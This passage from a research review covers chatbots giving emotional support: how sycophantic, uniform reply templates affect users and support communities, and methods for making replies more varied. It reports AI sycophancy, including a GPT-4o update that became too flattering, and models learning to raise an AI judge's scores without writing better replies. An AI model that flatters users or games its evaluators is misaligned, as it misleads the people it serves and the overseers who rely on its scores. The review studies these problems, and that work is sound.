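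A phrase borrowed from a chatbot may therefore work well until the reader suspects its source. If such suspicion became common, people might turn to things a chatbot can't easily supply, such as a shared memory or a visit. That would slow the template's spread, but no one has tested whether this is happening.

### What people come to expect from friends

The clearest evidence of changed expectations comes from experiments in early 2026. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared an affirming version of GPT-4o with a neutral version stripped of validating language, one of the template's main tactics.

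After one conversation with an AI model about a personal problem, 592 people said how they expected a talk with a friend, partner or relative to go. Those who had used the affirming version of the model expected to need 0.18 standard deviations more effort to be understood. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough.

In a larger experiment, 1,364 people were assigned to use an affirming, neutral or challenging AI, or none, for three weeks. Satisfaction with real-world social interactions was 5.51 out of 7 in the affirming group and 5.70 in the neutral group. The affirming group spent no less time with other people and did not feel significantly less understood by them. But they felt almost as well understood by the AI as by people, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that this gap, which was smaller than in the neutral group, statistically accounted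 for much of their lower satisfaction.

A difference of 0.19 points is small, and the researchers had chosen topics where affirmation might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Participants never said how they wanted their friends to respond. They may have been comparing how easily they felt understood, without wanting friends to paraphrase and validate.

Contact with AI can also change whom people turn to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) assigned people to discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 or another participant. Of those who had talked to AI, 70.1% said they would choose it over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. In a 28-day study of 981 people, conducted with OpenAI, daily conversations also shifted preferences from humans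 towards AI, but only when they became personal.

People may choose AI over a stranger without expecting their friends to behave like AI. Interviews address that expectation more directly, with mixed results. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), some young adults with AI partners expected future human partners to give them as much emotional support as the AI did. The study also cites research in which companion apps made users more open with other people. Users in *Digital Companionship* (2025) described chatbots as supplements to human relationships. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) suggests that teenagers could come to judge human relationships, which are slower and more demanding, by a chatbot's responsiveness. These accounts come mainly from people with unusually close ties to chatbots, so they can't show how common such changes are.

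None of these studies measured how the friends responded. If the man with the silent friend came to want more validation, his neighbour might learn to provide it, or she might find him demanding and call less often. To find out, researchers would need to follow pairs of friends for years, label the tactics in messages they wrote without AI, and compare those messages with ones from friends who don't use chatbots. The podcast data cover a long enough period, but they track single words, and the experiments on expectations lasted no more than a month.

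## What happens to a community whose members get the same advice?

When everyone in a community takes the same advice, nobody learns whether something else would have worked better, and if the advice is wrong, it fails everyone at once. The community can lose out even if the advice is better for each member than what they would otherwise have heard. How much this matters depends on whether people compare results and how closely they follow advice. There is no good evidence that chatbots have emptied online support groups, but researchers have hardly begun to measure whether the replies people get there have changed.

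### From hiring to comfort

A monoculture exists when many people or institutions rely on the same system. The word comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region that grows only one crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a monoculture can do harm even without such a disaster.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates, one after the other. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm ranked the candidates itself, it would hire the one it judged best of those remaining, which would sometimes correct the algorithm's mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions,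 it is rational for both firms to use a slightly more accurate algorithm even though they would hire better people if neither did.

This loss arises because the firms compete for people who can take only one job. People seeking comfort mostly don't compete for it. Reassuring a woman who has moved her father into a care home leaves just as much reassurance for a student who has failed an exam. People who get the same advice compete only when it directs them to something scarce, such as one tutor's office hour that a chatbot recommends to the whole class.

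A second argument about monoculture carries over better. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied people whom every system fails, such as an applicant whom every employer's software rejects. They measured how far the failures coincide:

`homogenization = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates`

Suppose three chatbots each give an unsuitable reply to 20% of seekers. If their failures were unrelated, all three would fail the same seeker 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three instead fail 8% of seekers, that is ten times as many, and many people who switch chatbots after a bad reply will get another one. In Bommasani and colleagues' experiments, which didn't involve comfort, systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Sharing an underlying model had mixed effects, depending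 on how developers adapted it.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that this worry is weaker in hiring than it looks. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. The firms can't all hire the same top candidate, so they must move down the list. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

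The number of people who get bad advice isn't fixed. If every chatbot misjudges people who find it intrusive to have their troubles restated, all of those people lose out, and nobody else benefits from their loss. Likewise, every grieving person can benefit if every chatbot handles grief well. A shared adviser's mistakes and strengths therefore both affect more people.

### Five friends with the same problem

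A group can be less likely to find advice that works if everyone asks the same adviser, even a better one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the student and four friends have all failed the exam, and that whatever works for one of them would work for all. If each asks a different adviser, and each adviser is independently right 60% of the time, the chance that at least one of the five gets advice that works is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. If all five ask one adviser who is right 70% of the time and tells them all the same thing, the chance is 70%.

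Each friend is still better off with the shared adviser, which helps 3.5 of the five on average, compared with 3 for the separate advisers. Variety helps the group only if friends who got bad advice can copy those whose advice worked. Separate advisers become better for the group overall once about 26% of the friends who got bad advice do this. Copying can't help with the shared adviser, because its advice works for all five or for none.

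People find it harder to compare how well advice worked for personal troubles than for exams. A man whose oldest friend has stopped answering him may not know for months whether the advice he got worked, and he may not want to discuss it. Advice that repairs his friendship might also ruin someone else's.

The example also assumes that human advisers make unrelated mistakes, but Hedden and Raghavan point out that people share biases, such as hiring managers' tendency to overrate attractive candidates. The students' parents might all tell them to work harder when the problem is how they revise. A chatbot also doesn't always give everyone the same answer. The table shows the chance that at least one of the five friends gets advice that works if all five sometimes get identical advice and otherwise get independent advice.

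| How often all five get identical advice | Answers right 60% of the time | Answers right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 99% | 99.8% |
| Half the time | 79% | 85% |
| Always | 60% | 70% |

The original comparison was between 99% for people whose recommendations never coincide and 70% for a chatbot whose recommendations always do. In any one row, the more accurate adviser is better for the group as well as for each friend. The case against sharing a chatbot therefore holds only if its recommendations coincide much more often than people's do. There is fairly strong evidence that chatbots share an approach, but much less evidence that they recommend the same actions.

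### Finding out what works

A community can also learn over time, and Hedden and Raghavan consider this the most compelling objection to monoculture. They model a long line of people who each choose between two options with unknown success rates. Everyone starts with the same few results and picks whichever option has the better record so far. In the monoculture, each person sees all earlier results. In the alternative, people are split into groups and see only their own group's results.

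An unlucky run can make the better option look worse. In the monoculture, everyone abandons it, so nobody discovers the mistake. Separate groups are unlikely to all have the same bad luck, so some keep using the better option. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough time, the monoculture is more likely to end up with evidence that favours the wrong option.

The proof applies when each person can take either option regardless of what others choose, which is true of most advice. But it measures what someone could learn by collecting every group's results at the end, so it also depends on people sharing them. And it describes an adviser that learns from outcomes, whereas the people who rate a chatbot's replies in training usually do so before anyone has acted on them.

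Hedden and Raghavan give two reasons why the danger is smaller in practice. A few people who have unusual tastes or ignore the recommendation may try the neglected option, and everyone can learn from them. A single system can also pool many independent judgements. In their hiring simulations, firms made better hires when they shared a ranking that averaged all their assessments than when each relied on its own.

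A chatbot trained on the advice of millions of people still discards the minority's view if it turns a slight majority preference into a near-universal habit. Averaging five assessments of one candidate, by contrast, uses all five.

### What a support group adds

According to *PeerPen* (2026), members of online mental health communities share personal experiences and receive empathy, encouragement and advice from people who have been through something similar. The template study found that, of these kinds of support, chatbots supply personal stories the least.

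Members of a group can also disagree. If one carer says that a specialist home was the best decision she ever made and another says she regrets it, the woman who feels guilty learns that both outcomes happen and can ask what made the difference. Members may know which local homes are short of staff, and they may ask her next month how her father is settling in. She may later answer someone else's question.

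A carer's conversation with a chatbot does not help the next carer, because nobody else can read it. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) note in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* that a public question leaves behind an answer that others can search for. If enough people stopped asking in public, the experience shared in those answers would go out of date, including for people who never use a chatbot.

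Chatbots could pass on some of this experience by searching the forums, but they seldom do. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) found that when searching was optional, GPT-4o mini searched the web for 3.6% of requests for advice and GPT-5 for 20%. When the researchers made them search, none of GPT-4o mini's 2,105 citations and only seven of GPT-5's 2,065 were to Reddit. Both models may still have learned from forum posts in training. Reddit's own AI search tool does draw on members' posts, but its summaries weakened first-person testimony more than the general chatbots' answers did. A reader may learn that some carers regret the move, but not what happened to any of them.

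### Have people stopped asking each other?

Ibrahim and Zaki provide the most direct evidence on posting. They counted monthly posts in 29 Reddit communities for emotional support, including ones for grief, suicidal thoughts and relationship trouble. They compared the six months from December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, with the same months a year earlier, and used 90 hobby communities to control for changes across Reddit.

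Posts in the support communities fell by about 2% relative to the hobby communities, with a 95% confidence interval from an 8% fall to a 5% rise. The study therefore found no significant change, but it can't rule out a modest one. Posts in 26 communities for practical questions, such as tax and car repairs, rose by about 5%, which was also not significant.

The result for the support communities is hard to interpret. Ibrahim and Zaki repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT could have had any effect, and found that these communities had typically been growing by about 11% a year relative to the hobby ones. Posting after ChatGPT's release was roughly 11% below that trend. But the earlier estimates ranged from a fall of 17% to a rise of 27%, and the communities had already recovered from a slump in 2020, so there is little reason to think the growth would have continued.

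This drift may explain why earlier studies disagree. Gao and Hahn reported that posting fell by 8.3% in 17 Reddit advice communities, but they compared those communities only with their own activity a year earlier. Some researchers expect support groups to hold up well because people go there for recognition from other people. Others expect the most personal groups to shrink first because it is easier to confide in a machine that doesn't judge. Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that the data from around ChatGPT's launch can't settle the matter.

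Post counts could also stay level if AI-written posts replaced human ones. Ibrahim and Zaki checked this with software that estimates how machine-like a text is. Between 2021–22 and 2024–25, the share of AI-written posts seems to have risen by 3 to 5 percentage points more in the support communities than in the hobby ones. For comments, the difference was close to zero. But the software often missed comments written by some newer models, so these figures don't rule out AI-written replies.

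An earlier study, *Machines in the Crowd?* by La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), also found little AI-written text in sensitive communities. It covered 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024. The share of comments that looked machine-written reached 8.5% one month in a community for teenagers, but it was minimal in communities for suicidal thoughts and mental health. The study counted only comments of at least 250 tokens, or perhaps 190 words. The comments Saha and colleagues collected were much shorter on average, so this minimum excludes most of the replies people in distress receive.

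The AI-written comments that did appear were warmer than human ones and got similar numbers of votes, so voting would do little to keep them out if members posted more of them.

None of this shows whether the same people are still taking part. Long-standing members might have left for chatbots while newcomers replaced them, and Ibrahim and Zaki chose not to follow individual accounts because doing so could identify vulnerable people. Nobody seems to have measured whether members answer one another less often, or differently, since they began using chatbots. Private groups, smaller communities and groups in other languages are also largely unstudied.

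### When the shared adviser changes

People who confide in the same chatbot also depend on the decisions of the company that runs it. Suppose five friends each have a different human confidant, and each confidant has a 5% chance of moving away in a given year. The chance that all five leave in the same year is about one in three million. If the friends all rely on one chatbot that has a 5% chance of disappearing that year, the chance that they all lose their confidant is one in 20. The average number of losses is the same, but if the chatbot disappears, none of the friends still has a confidant to share with the others.

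OpenAI's GPT-4o is the best-documented case. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) traces its history in ChatGPT, where it was the default model for 451 days.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| April 2025 | An update makes the model too flattering, and OpenAI reverses it |
| August 2025 | OpenAI replaces it with GPT-5, then restores it after protests |
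| September 2025 | OpenAI confirms that ChatGPT may switch models during emotional conversations, whatever the user chose |
| February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT with about two weeks' notice |

The September change matters most for comfort because it left users with the least control over which model answered when they were upset. OpenAI presented it as a safety measure, and a model better suited to a crisis may well have helped some of them more.

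In August 2025, one student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from nine days of the protest over the loss of GPT-4o. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for practical tasks such as creative work. Lai argues that private complaints became a collective protest about users' rights because users could no longer choose their model.

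These posts came from 381 accounts, all using the protest's hashtag, so they can't show how common such distress was. They also don't show that the replacement gave worse support. Users called the later models cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT generations, disputes that explanation. People may miss a familiar manner even if the new one is just as kind.

When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement, it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. This figure probably understates demand, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only as an option for paying users. Even 0.1% of 800 million users would be 800,000 people. OpenAI also said complaints about losing GPT-4o had led it to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and add settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It then withdrew GPT-5.1 in March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring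 GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

The protest has continued through the release of several successors. In October 2026, some users were still asking OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights, the trained numbers that would let others run it, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). Developers can still reach the model through OpenAI's programming interface, but that access is due to end on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). Users reacted similarly in November, when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6. Blake reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) that fans consider its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior.

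Central control also makes mistakes easier to correct. In the April 2025 episode, a faulty update made the model flatter people everywhere, and the company fixed it by reversing that update. If millions of human friends had the same habit of flattery, nobody could correct them all in a week. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination in hiring may be easier to detect and remove when it comes from one algorithm rather than many.

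### Wasn't advice always uniform?

Uniform advice is much older than chatbots. A self-help book gives every reader the same chapters, a newspaper columnist prints one answer for thousands of people with similar troubles, and helplines train their volunteers to follow a common approach. If a chatbot mostly replaces these sources, the community loses little variety and may get better advice. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) cites an experiment in which people read both ChatGPT's and the columnists' answers to 50 dilemmas from advice columns. Participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more balanced, empathetic and helpful, but still preferred to take their own problems to a human.

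Readers of an advice column know they have all read the same thing, but a chatbot's reply is private and mentions the seeker's own circumstances, so two friends may think their advice came from separate sources. If five independent advisers, each right 60% of the time, all choose the same one of two courses of action, they will be right about 88% of the time. If the five replies came from one chatbot that is right 70% of the time and always gives the same answer, their agreement adds nothing to that 70%. Friends who don't realise their replies share a source may trust the advice too much.

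Advice may also change behaviour less than the monoculture argument assumes. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) offered participants the chance to win £97 in a lottery and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and the rest had no advice. The researchers gave the AI and the human advisers much the same information about the task.

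| | AI advice | Human advice | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Advisers who affirmed the person's plans | 87% | 47% | – |
| Average amount suggested, where there was one | £36.70 | £35.90 | – |

Participants found the AI much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but the differences in donations were not statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out a real effect. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with AI advice lowering donations by as much as £10 or raising them by as much as £1, compared with no advice.

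The donations also seem to have varied about as much in all three groups, judging by the confidence intervals, so there is no sign that talking to the same model made people's decisions more alike. This fits the experiment on personal dilemmas, where the shift in people's values soon faded.

Giving away possible winnings is different from deciding whether to leave a partner, and people in distress may rely more on advice. Maier and colleagues cite a study by Luettgau and colleagues that found people readily follow personal advice from AI, but it doesn't improve their well-being. If people do follow such advice, a shared mistake could still spread widely.

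When Maier and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 on its own how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, its suggestions varied about as much as the human advisers' did, and the researchers think this is because it accommodated each person's point of view. If the five friends consulted it, they might therefore get five different answers, each leaning towards what that friend already thought. The group's views would stay as varied as before, but none of the friends would have gained an independent opinion.

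## Can replies be made more varied without making them worse?

Developers can make a model's replies more varied without making them worse, but only if the model also gets better at matching its approach to the person. Changing the prompt is easy and increases variety, but its effects on quality are mixed. Raters expected advice from the best retrained model so far to help slightly more in the long run than the original model's, but they also thought it more likely to do harm.

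A supporter who challenges people at random is more varied than one who always reassures them, but not necessarily more useful. Kumar and colleagues, who defined the five advisory personas, therefore track two rates when they try to repair a model. The warranted challenge rate is how often the model challenges people without contempt in 642 situations where an AI judge thought they needed it. The unwarranted challenge rate is how often it challenges people in 605 other situations where they didn't need it. Random variety raises both rates, while better judgement mainly raises the first. In one test, the finished version of Olmo 3 failed most of the people who needed a challenge. Its warranted challenge rate was 16%, and its unwarranted rate was 1%.

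### Asking for variety

Verbalized sampling, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed in 2025, needs only a different prompt. An app asks the model for several replies instead of one, with a probability for each, then picks one at random using those probabilities. For the man whose oldest friend has stopped answering him, a model might give a reassuring reply a probability of 0.5, a practical plan 0.3, and a question about their last conversation 0.2, so about one in five men in his situation would get the question.

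The method asks for a set of replies because the most typical answer to that request is a varied list, whereas the most typical answer to a request for one reply is the most common reply. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which illustrates the method with jokes about coffee, warns that too much diversity produces random, unhelpful answers. This is a problem when offering comfort, because a reply picked at random is picked without regard to what would suit this particular man. He could read the whole list and choose, but someone in distress may not want to do that.

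Much of the benefit may come from asking for several answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared prompts using a score for how much of the range of possible answers a list covered. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o scored 92.8% when asked only for all the answers and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model scored 92.4% and 93.8% on the same two prompts. The original wording of verbalized sampling produced lower scores, 77.6% for GPT-4o and 89.3% for Llama.

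Zhan and colleagues tried the method on supportive conversations with two small models, Qwen3 1.7B and 4B. An AI judge scored the replies for empathy on a five-point scale, and the average fell from 3.60 to 3.22 for the smaller model and from 3.75 to 3.51 for the larger. Tactic stickiness also fell, from 0.51 to 0.41 for the smaller model and from 0.57 to 0.39 for the larger. But the replies were shorter and used about three tactics instead of four and a half, so fewer tactics would recur by chance. By a rough calculation, that accounts for all of the drop in stickiness in the smaller model and most of it in the larger one. Zhan and colleagues suspect the method doesn't work well on models this small.

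A more specific prompt did better. It defined the ten tactics, listed those used in each earlier turn, and told the model to favour ones it hadn't used yet. Stickiness fell to 0.40 in both models. Empathy rose to 3.89 in the smaller model and hardly changed in the larger one, at 3.78. The larger model used about as many tactics per reply as before, so shorter replies can't explain its lower stickiness. However, it turned the conversation towards itself more often.

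The largest test of prompting used metaphors. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues concluded that restoring variety would require changes to training, because a sampling method designed to increase it had made little difference. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed that study in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and replied that the failure of one sampling method doesn't rule out others. They added that human ratings collected by the method's developers show no gain in diversity from it.

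Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, using a plain request and five rewordings. One rewording asked the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Another told it to work out what most models would write and then write something else. All five rewordings raised most of the embedding-based measures of diversity. Among answers that an AI labeller could sort by idea, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings.

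Less encouragingly, the effective number of different ideas rose from 3.3 to at most 4.0, which was not a statistically significant increase. The share of answers that the labeller couldn't sort roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%, so some of the extra variety may just be obscurity. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test whether the reworded prompts produced good metaphors. The woman who feels guilty about her father's care home probably doesn't want a startling reply, even if a startling image might improve a poem.

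Drawing more replies from the same model is unlikely to produce the missing kinds of advice either. Kumar and colleagues drew six replies per situation from Olmo 3 and checked whether at least one took the approach the situation called for. This happened in 97.2% of situations that called for support, 33.7% of those that called for practical help, and 7.9% of those that called for a challenge.

When the prompt described the approach a human adviser had taken, the rate of constructive challenges roughly tripled, to between 22% and 23%. The model can therefore write such challenges, but it seldom does so without a cue, and a chatbot in ordinary use has no human reply to provide one.

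### Tailoring replies to the person

Personalisation might supply such a cue, but Google DeepMind's five-day trial of relationship advice gives little sign that it improves support. Akbulut and colleagues found that participants rated the model with summaries of earlier conversations 0.67 standard deviations more personalised than the ordinary model, and the one with a questionnaire-based profile 0.79 more. But they didn't find either model's replies more appropriate than the ordinary model's.

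At first, participants were also less willing to follow advice from the personalised models, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The model with memory had no stored information in the first session, so its instructions to personalise may have made people less receptive. The gap for the model with a profile narrowed over the week.

The profile may have had one benefit outside the chat. After five days, people who used the ordinary model or the one with memory felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Those who used the model with a profile felt about as comfortable as before with friends and experts, although only the difference for experts was statistically clear. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person.

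The trial did not measure whether replies to different people became less alike. Personalisation could even narrow the range of replies each person receives. If a model learns that the student who failed his exam likes reassurance and that his classmate likes blunt advice, it may mostly give each of them the kind of reply they like. The two students would then receive more different replies, but each would see fewer kinds.

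### Editing what a person wrote

A model can also polish a human reply, which might keep the writer's experience while improving the prose. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 25 posts from a Reddit community about self-discipline, using the top-rated comment on each post and a reply from GPT-4o. A model edited each text in two ways, once by finding gaps itself and once by following suggestions from people who give advice at work, such as teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches. Another 49 people in similar jobs then ranked the four versions without knowing where each came from.

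| Starting text | Who suggested the edits | Rank for overall effectiveness | Rank for long-term benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comment | Model | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4o reply | Model | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o reply | People | 3 | 2 |
| Reddit comment | People | 4 | 4 |

Human comments that the model edited on its own ranked first overall, but third when raters considered the next few months. Length may explain part of their success. Although instructed to make small edits and keep the writer's voice, the model lengthened these comments from 113 words to 317 on average, so at least 64% of the words were new. The comments it edited using people's suggestions stayed at about 120 words and came last.

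These rankings can't show whether editing preserves variety. If the model adds the same validation and the same plan to every comment, the comments will become more alike even if each keeps its own story. The edited Reddit comments do seem to keep some of their writers' style, since raters were less likely to judge them to be AI-written than the edited GPT-4o replies. The method needs a person to write first, so it would suit a support group better than a student who is alone at 2 a.m.

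### Training a model to change tactics

MINT, short for Multi-turn Inter-tactic Novelty Training, is Zhan and colleagues' method for making a model vary its tactics as a conversation goes on. It uses reinforcement learning and repeats four steps:

1. The model reads a conversation and writes eight possible replies to the latest message.
2. A second model labels the tactics in each sentence. It learned to do this from 3,164 sentences that people had labelled.
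3. Each reply gets a score for novelty, based on how far its tactics depart from those in the previous turn, and a score for quality. The quality score comes from a model trained on more than 36,000 preferences between counselling replies.
4. Training makes the replies with above-average combined scores more likely.

The novelty score is the KL divergence between two sets of tactics:

`novelty = sum over the ten tactics of Q × ln(Q / P)`

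Q is a tactic's share of the new reply, and P is its share of the previous turn. To avoid dividing by zero, the calculation adds 0.1 to every tactic's count before working out the shares. It also caps the score at 5.

Suppose the previous turn had two sentences of validation and two of advice. Each of those tactics then has a share of 2.1/5, or 0.42, and each of the other eight has a share of 0.1/5, or 0.02. A new reply with the same mix scores 0. One that keeps the validation but replaces the advice with two questions scores 1.22, and one with two questions and two reappraisals scores 2.44.

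Zhan and colleagues also tried rewarding breadth, which is how many tactics a reply uses and how evenly it uses them. They measured it by the entropy of how the reply's sentences are shared among tactics. All three replies in the example score 1.35 because each divides its sentences equally between two tactics. A reply with one sentence for each of four tactics would score 1.80.

Before combining the scores, MINT rescales each type so that the lowest in the group becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the group had only those three replies, their novelty scores would become 0, 0.5 and 1. If their rescaled quality scores were 1, 0.7 and 0, the totals would be 1, 1.2 and 1, so training would favour the second reply, which keeps the validation and adds questions.

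In the example, the worst reply gets the same total as the best one because its novelty makes up for its poor quality. Zhan and colleagues describe the quality score as an anchor, meaning that replies earn credit for variety only when they are supportive, but adding the scores together doesn't guarantee this.

They tested several versions on 315 turns from 50 conversations.

| Method | Empathy, 1.7B | Stickiness, 1.7B | Empathy, 4B | Stickiness, 4B |
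|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 3.60 | 0.51 | 3.75 | 0.57 |
| Prompt that lists earlier tactics | 3.89 | 0.40 | 3.78 | 0.40 |
| Training for quality | 4.42 | 0.65 | 4.62 | 0.67 |
| Training for quality and novelty | 4.54 | 0.51 | 4.67 | 0.42 |
| Training for quality and breadth | 3.56 | 0.86 | 3.49 | 0.86 |
| Training for all three | 4.25 | 0.64 | 4.08 | 0.72 |

The best version rewarded quality and novelty but not breadth. Compared with the plain prompt, it raised empathy by an average of 25.3% across the two models and lowered stickiness by 26.3% in the 4B model, but did not lower it in the 1.7B model.

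Most of the gain in empathy came from the quality score, since training for quality alone raised empathy by about 23%. But that training also made the models more repetitive, and adding the novelty score reversed this. The 4B model used about as many tactics per reply as it did with the plain prompt, so its lower stickiness came from changing tactics between turns. The prompt that lists earlier tactics reduced stickiness about as much without training, but barely raised that model's empathy.

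When rewarded for breadth, the 4B model began to use almost nine of the ten tactics in every reply, which left little to vary from turn to turn. It also talked about itself far more. Another version rewarded unpredictable wording instead of varied tactics, and its stickiness scores of 0.63 and 0.57 were no better than the plain prompt's. Training a model to vary its wording may therefore not change the template its replies follow.

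The empathy scores are less certain than the stickiness scores. They come from an AI judge that agreed moderately well with experts but gave the human supporters an average of only 2.90, lower than any of the models. The human turns were about 21 words long, while the best version's were about 170, so the judge may reward thoroughness that a person would find excessive in a chat. MINT's higher scores do have some basis, though, because the trained 4B model encouraged people to say more and gave much less unsolicited advice.

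MINT also doesn't teach a model which tactic a person needs. It rewards a change from the previous turn even if someone in grief needs the same validation twice. The score compares each turn only with the one before it, so a model that alternated between two fixed patterns would score well. It also compares turns only within a single conversation, so every seeker could receive the same sequence of tactics. Zhan and colleagues have not tested MINT with real people in live conversations, partly because participants would have to share distressing experiences with an experimental system.

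### Teaching the approach before the wording

The persona repair experiments deal more directly with whether a reply suits the situation. Kumar and colleagues first fine-tuned Olmo 3 on human replies, which raised its effective number of personas from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40, compared with 4.08 for the human replies. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* similarly found that enough human examples brought the variety of four models' survey answers close to that of human respondents.

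But the replies got worse. In the 199 test situations where human advisers had offered a constructive challenge (a Stoic reply), 57% to 68% of the imitation models' replies were Doomers, harsh or cynical without being useful. In the 698 situations where advisers had given constructive support, 27% to 31% of the replies were Enablers, up from 12.5% for the original model. The models seem to have learned the bluntness and warmth of human advice more easily than the insight that makes either one helpful.

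In a blinded study, 178 people experienced in giving advice compared the replies. They ranked each imitation model's replies above the original's only about a quarter of the time, both for what the seeker would want now and for what would help in the long run. They also rated the imitation models' replies as more harmful, by more than a point on a seven-point scale. Training only on better human replies did not solve the problem.

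The researchers then used human replies to guide the approach and let the model supply the words. For each situation, a model first generated a rationale that could explain the human reply. Olmo 3 then wrote six replies, three with this rationale and three without it. An AI judge picked the reply whose approach was closest to the human's, and the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on those choices.

A further stage of reinforcement learning improved the quality of the replies. The model wrote eight new replies to each situation, and the judge scored them for tone, understanding, honesty, potential harm and unnecessary length. The judge no longer saw the human reply. To keep the model from learning human faults, a reply counted as fitting only if it took a constructive approach. If the human had replied as a Doomer, for example, the model was supposed to reply as a Stoic.

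| Training | Replies that fit the situation | Warranted challenges | Unwarranted challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human replies | Fewest of all methods | 52.6–55.5% | 11.5–14.5% |
| Learning the approach | 32.6% | 39.5% | 4.5% |
| Learning the approach, then quality | 40.7% | 51.0% | 6.4% |

The model trained in both stages made almost as many warranted challenges as the imitation models and about half as many unwarranted ones. The model trained for quality alone made only 28.6% of the warranted challenges, so learning the approach first seems to matter. On the ELEPHANT study's sycophancy tests, the two-stage model's score fell from 4.36 to 3.57 out of 5 for emotional validation and from 4.68 to 3.92 for accepting the person's framing.

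AI judges gave these scores, and a model can learn to raise a judge's scores without writing better replies. Kumar and colleagues measured this effect by having one judge pick the best of 64 replies and a second judge score the same picks. The improvement in approach was only 28% as large on the second judge's scores as on the first's, and the improvement in quality was 56% as large. Some of the gain in the table may therefore reflect the judges' preferences.

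A second study with 159 experienced advice-givers provides a better test. They ranked the two-stage model above the original 56.3% of the time for expected longer-term help (95% confidence interval 52.4% to 60.1%) and 49.5% of the time for immediate preference, which is about even. On a seven-point scale, they rated the two-stage model's replies slightly more honest, by 0.15 points, but also slightly more harmful, by 0.21 points, whereas the AI judges had predicted less harm.

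This is a modest success. The retrained model gave replies that fit the situation more often without losing immediate appeal, which imitation had failed to do. But its 56.3% win rate isn't far above the 50% expected if raters had no preference, and about six in ten of its replies still didn't fit the situation. The raters were also judging advice to other people, and nobody followed up with the seekers to see whether it helped.

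A developer would need to understand why perceived harm was higher before using this training. A challenge may just look riskier in a single reply than after several turns of listening. The model may also sometimes challenge people in ways that hurt them, and the AI judges may miss it.

### What the model's internal state predicts

A model might give the wrong kind of reply because it can't identify what the situation calls for, or because training has made it reassure people regardless. To distinguish between these explanations, Kumar and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple program that makes predictions from the numbers inside a model. They applied it after Olmo 3 had read a situation but before it began to reply, to predict whether support, challenge or practical help would fit.

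The probe identified the right approach 65.4% of the time, averaged equally over the three approaches, while the model's own replies took the right approach 30.8% of the time. A supporter who always chose the same approach would score 33.3%. The gap between the probe and the model was largest in situations that called for challenging the person. The probe identified 75% of these situations, but the model challenged the person in 5% of them.

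The result suggests that better training could help a model use information it already has, but it doesn't prove that the model can identify what people need. A simpler probe, given only the numbers that represent the words before the model processes them, reached 59.9%. Most of the signal may therefore come from obvious features of the message, such as a question about money or a complaint about a partner. A probe can also detect information that the model never uses.

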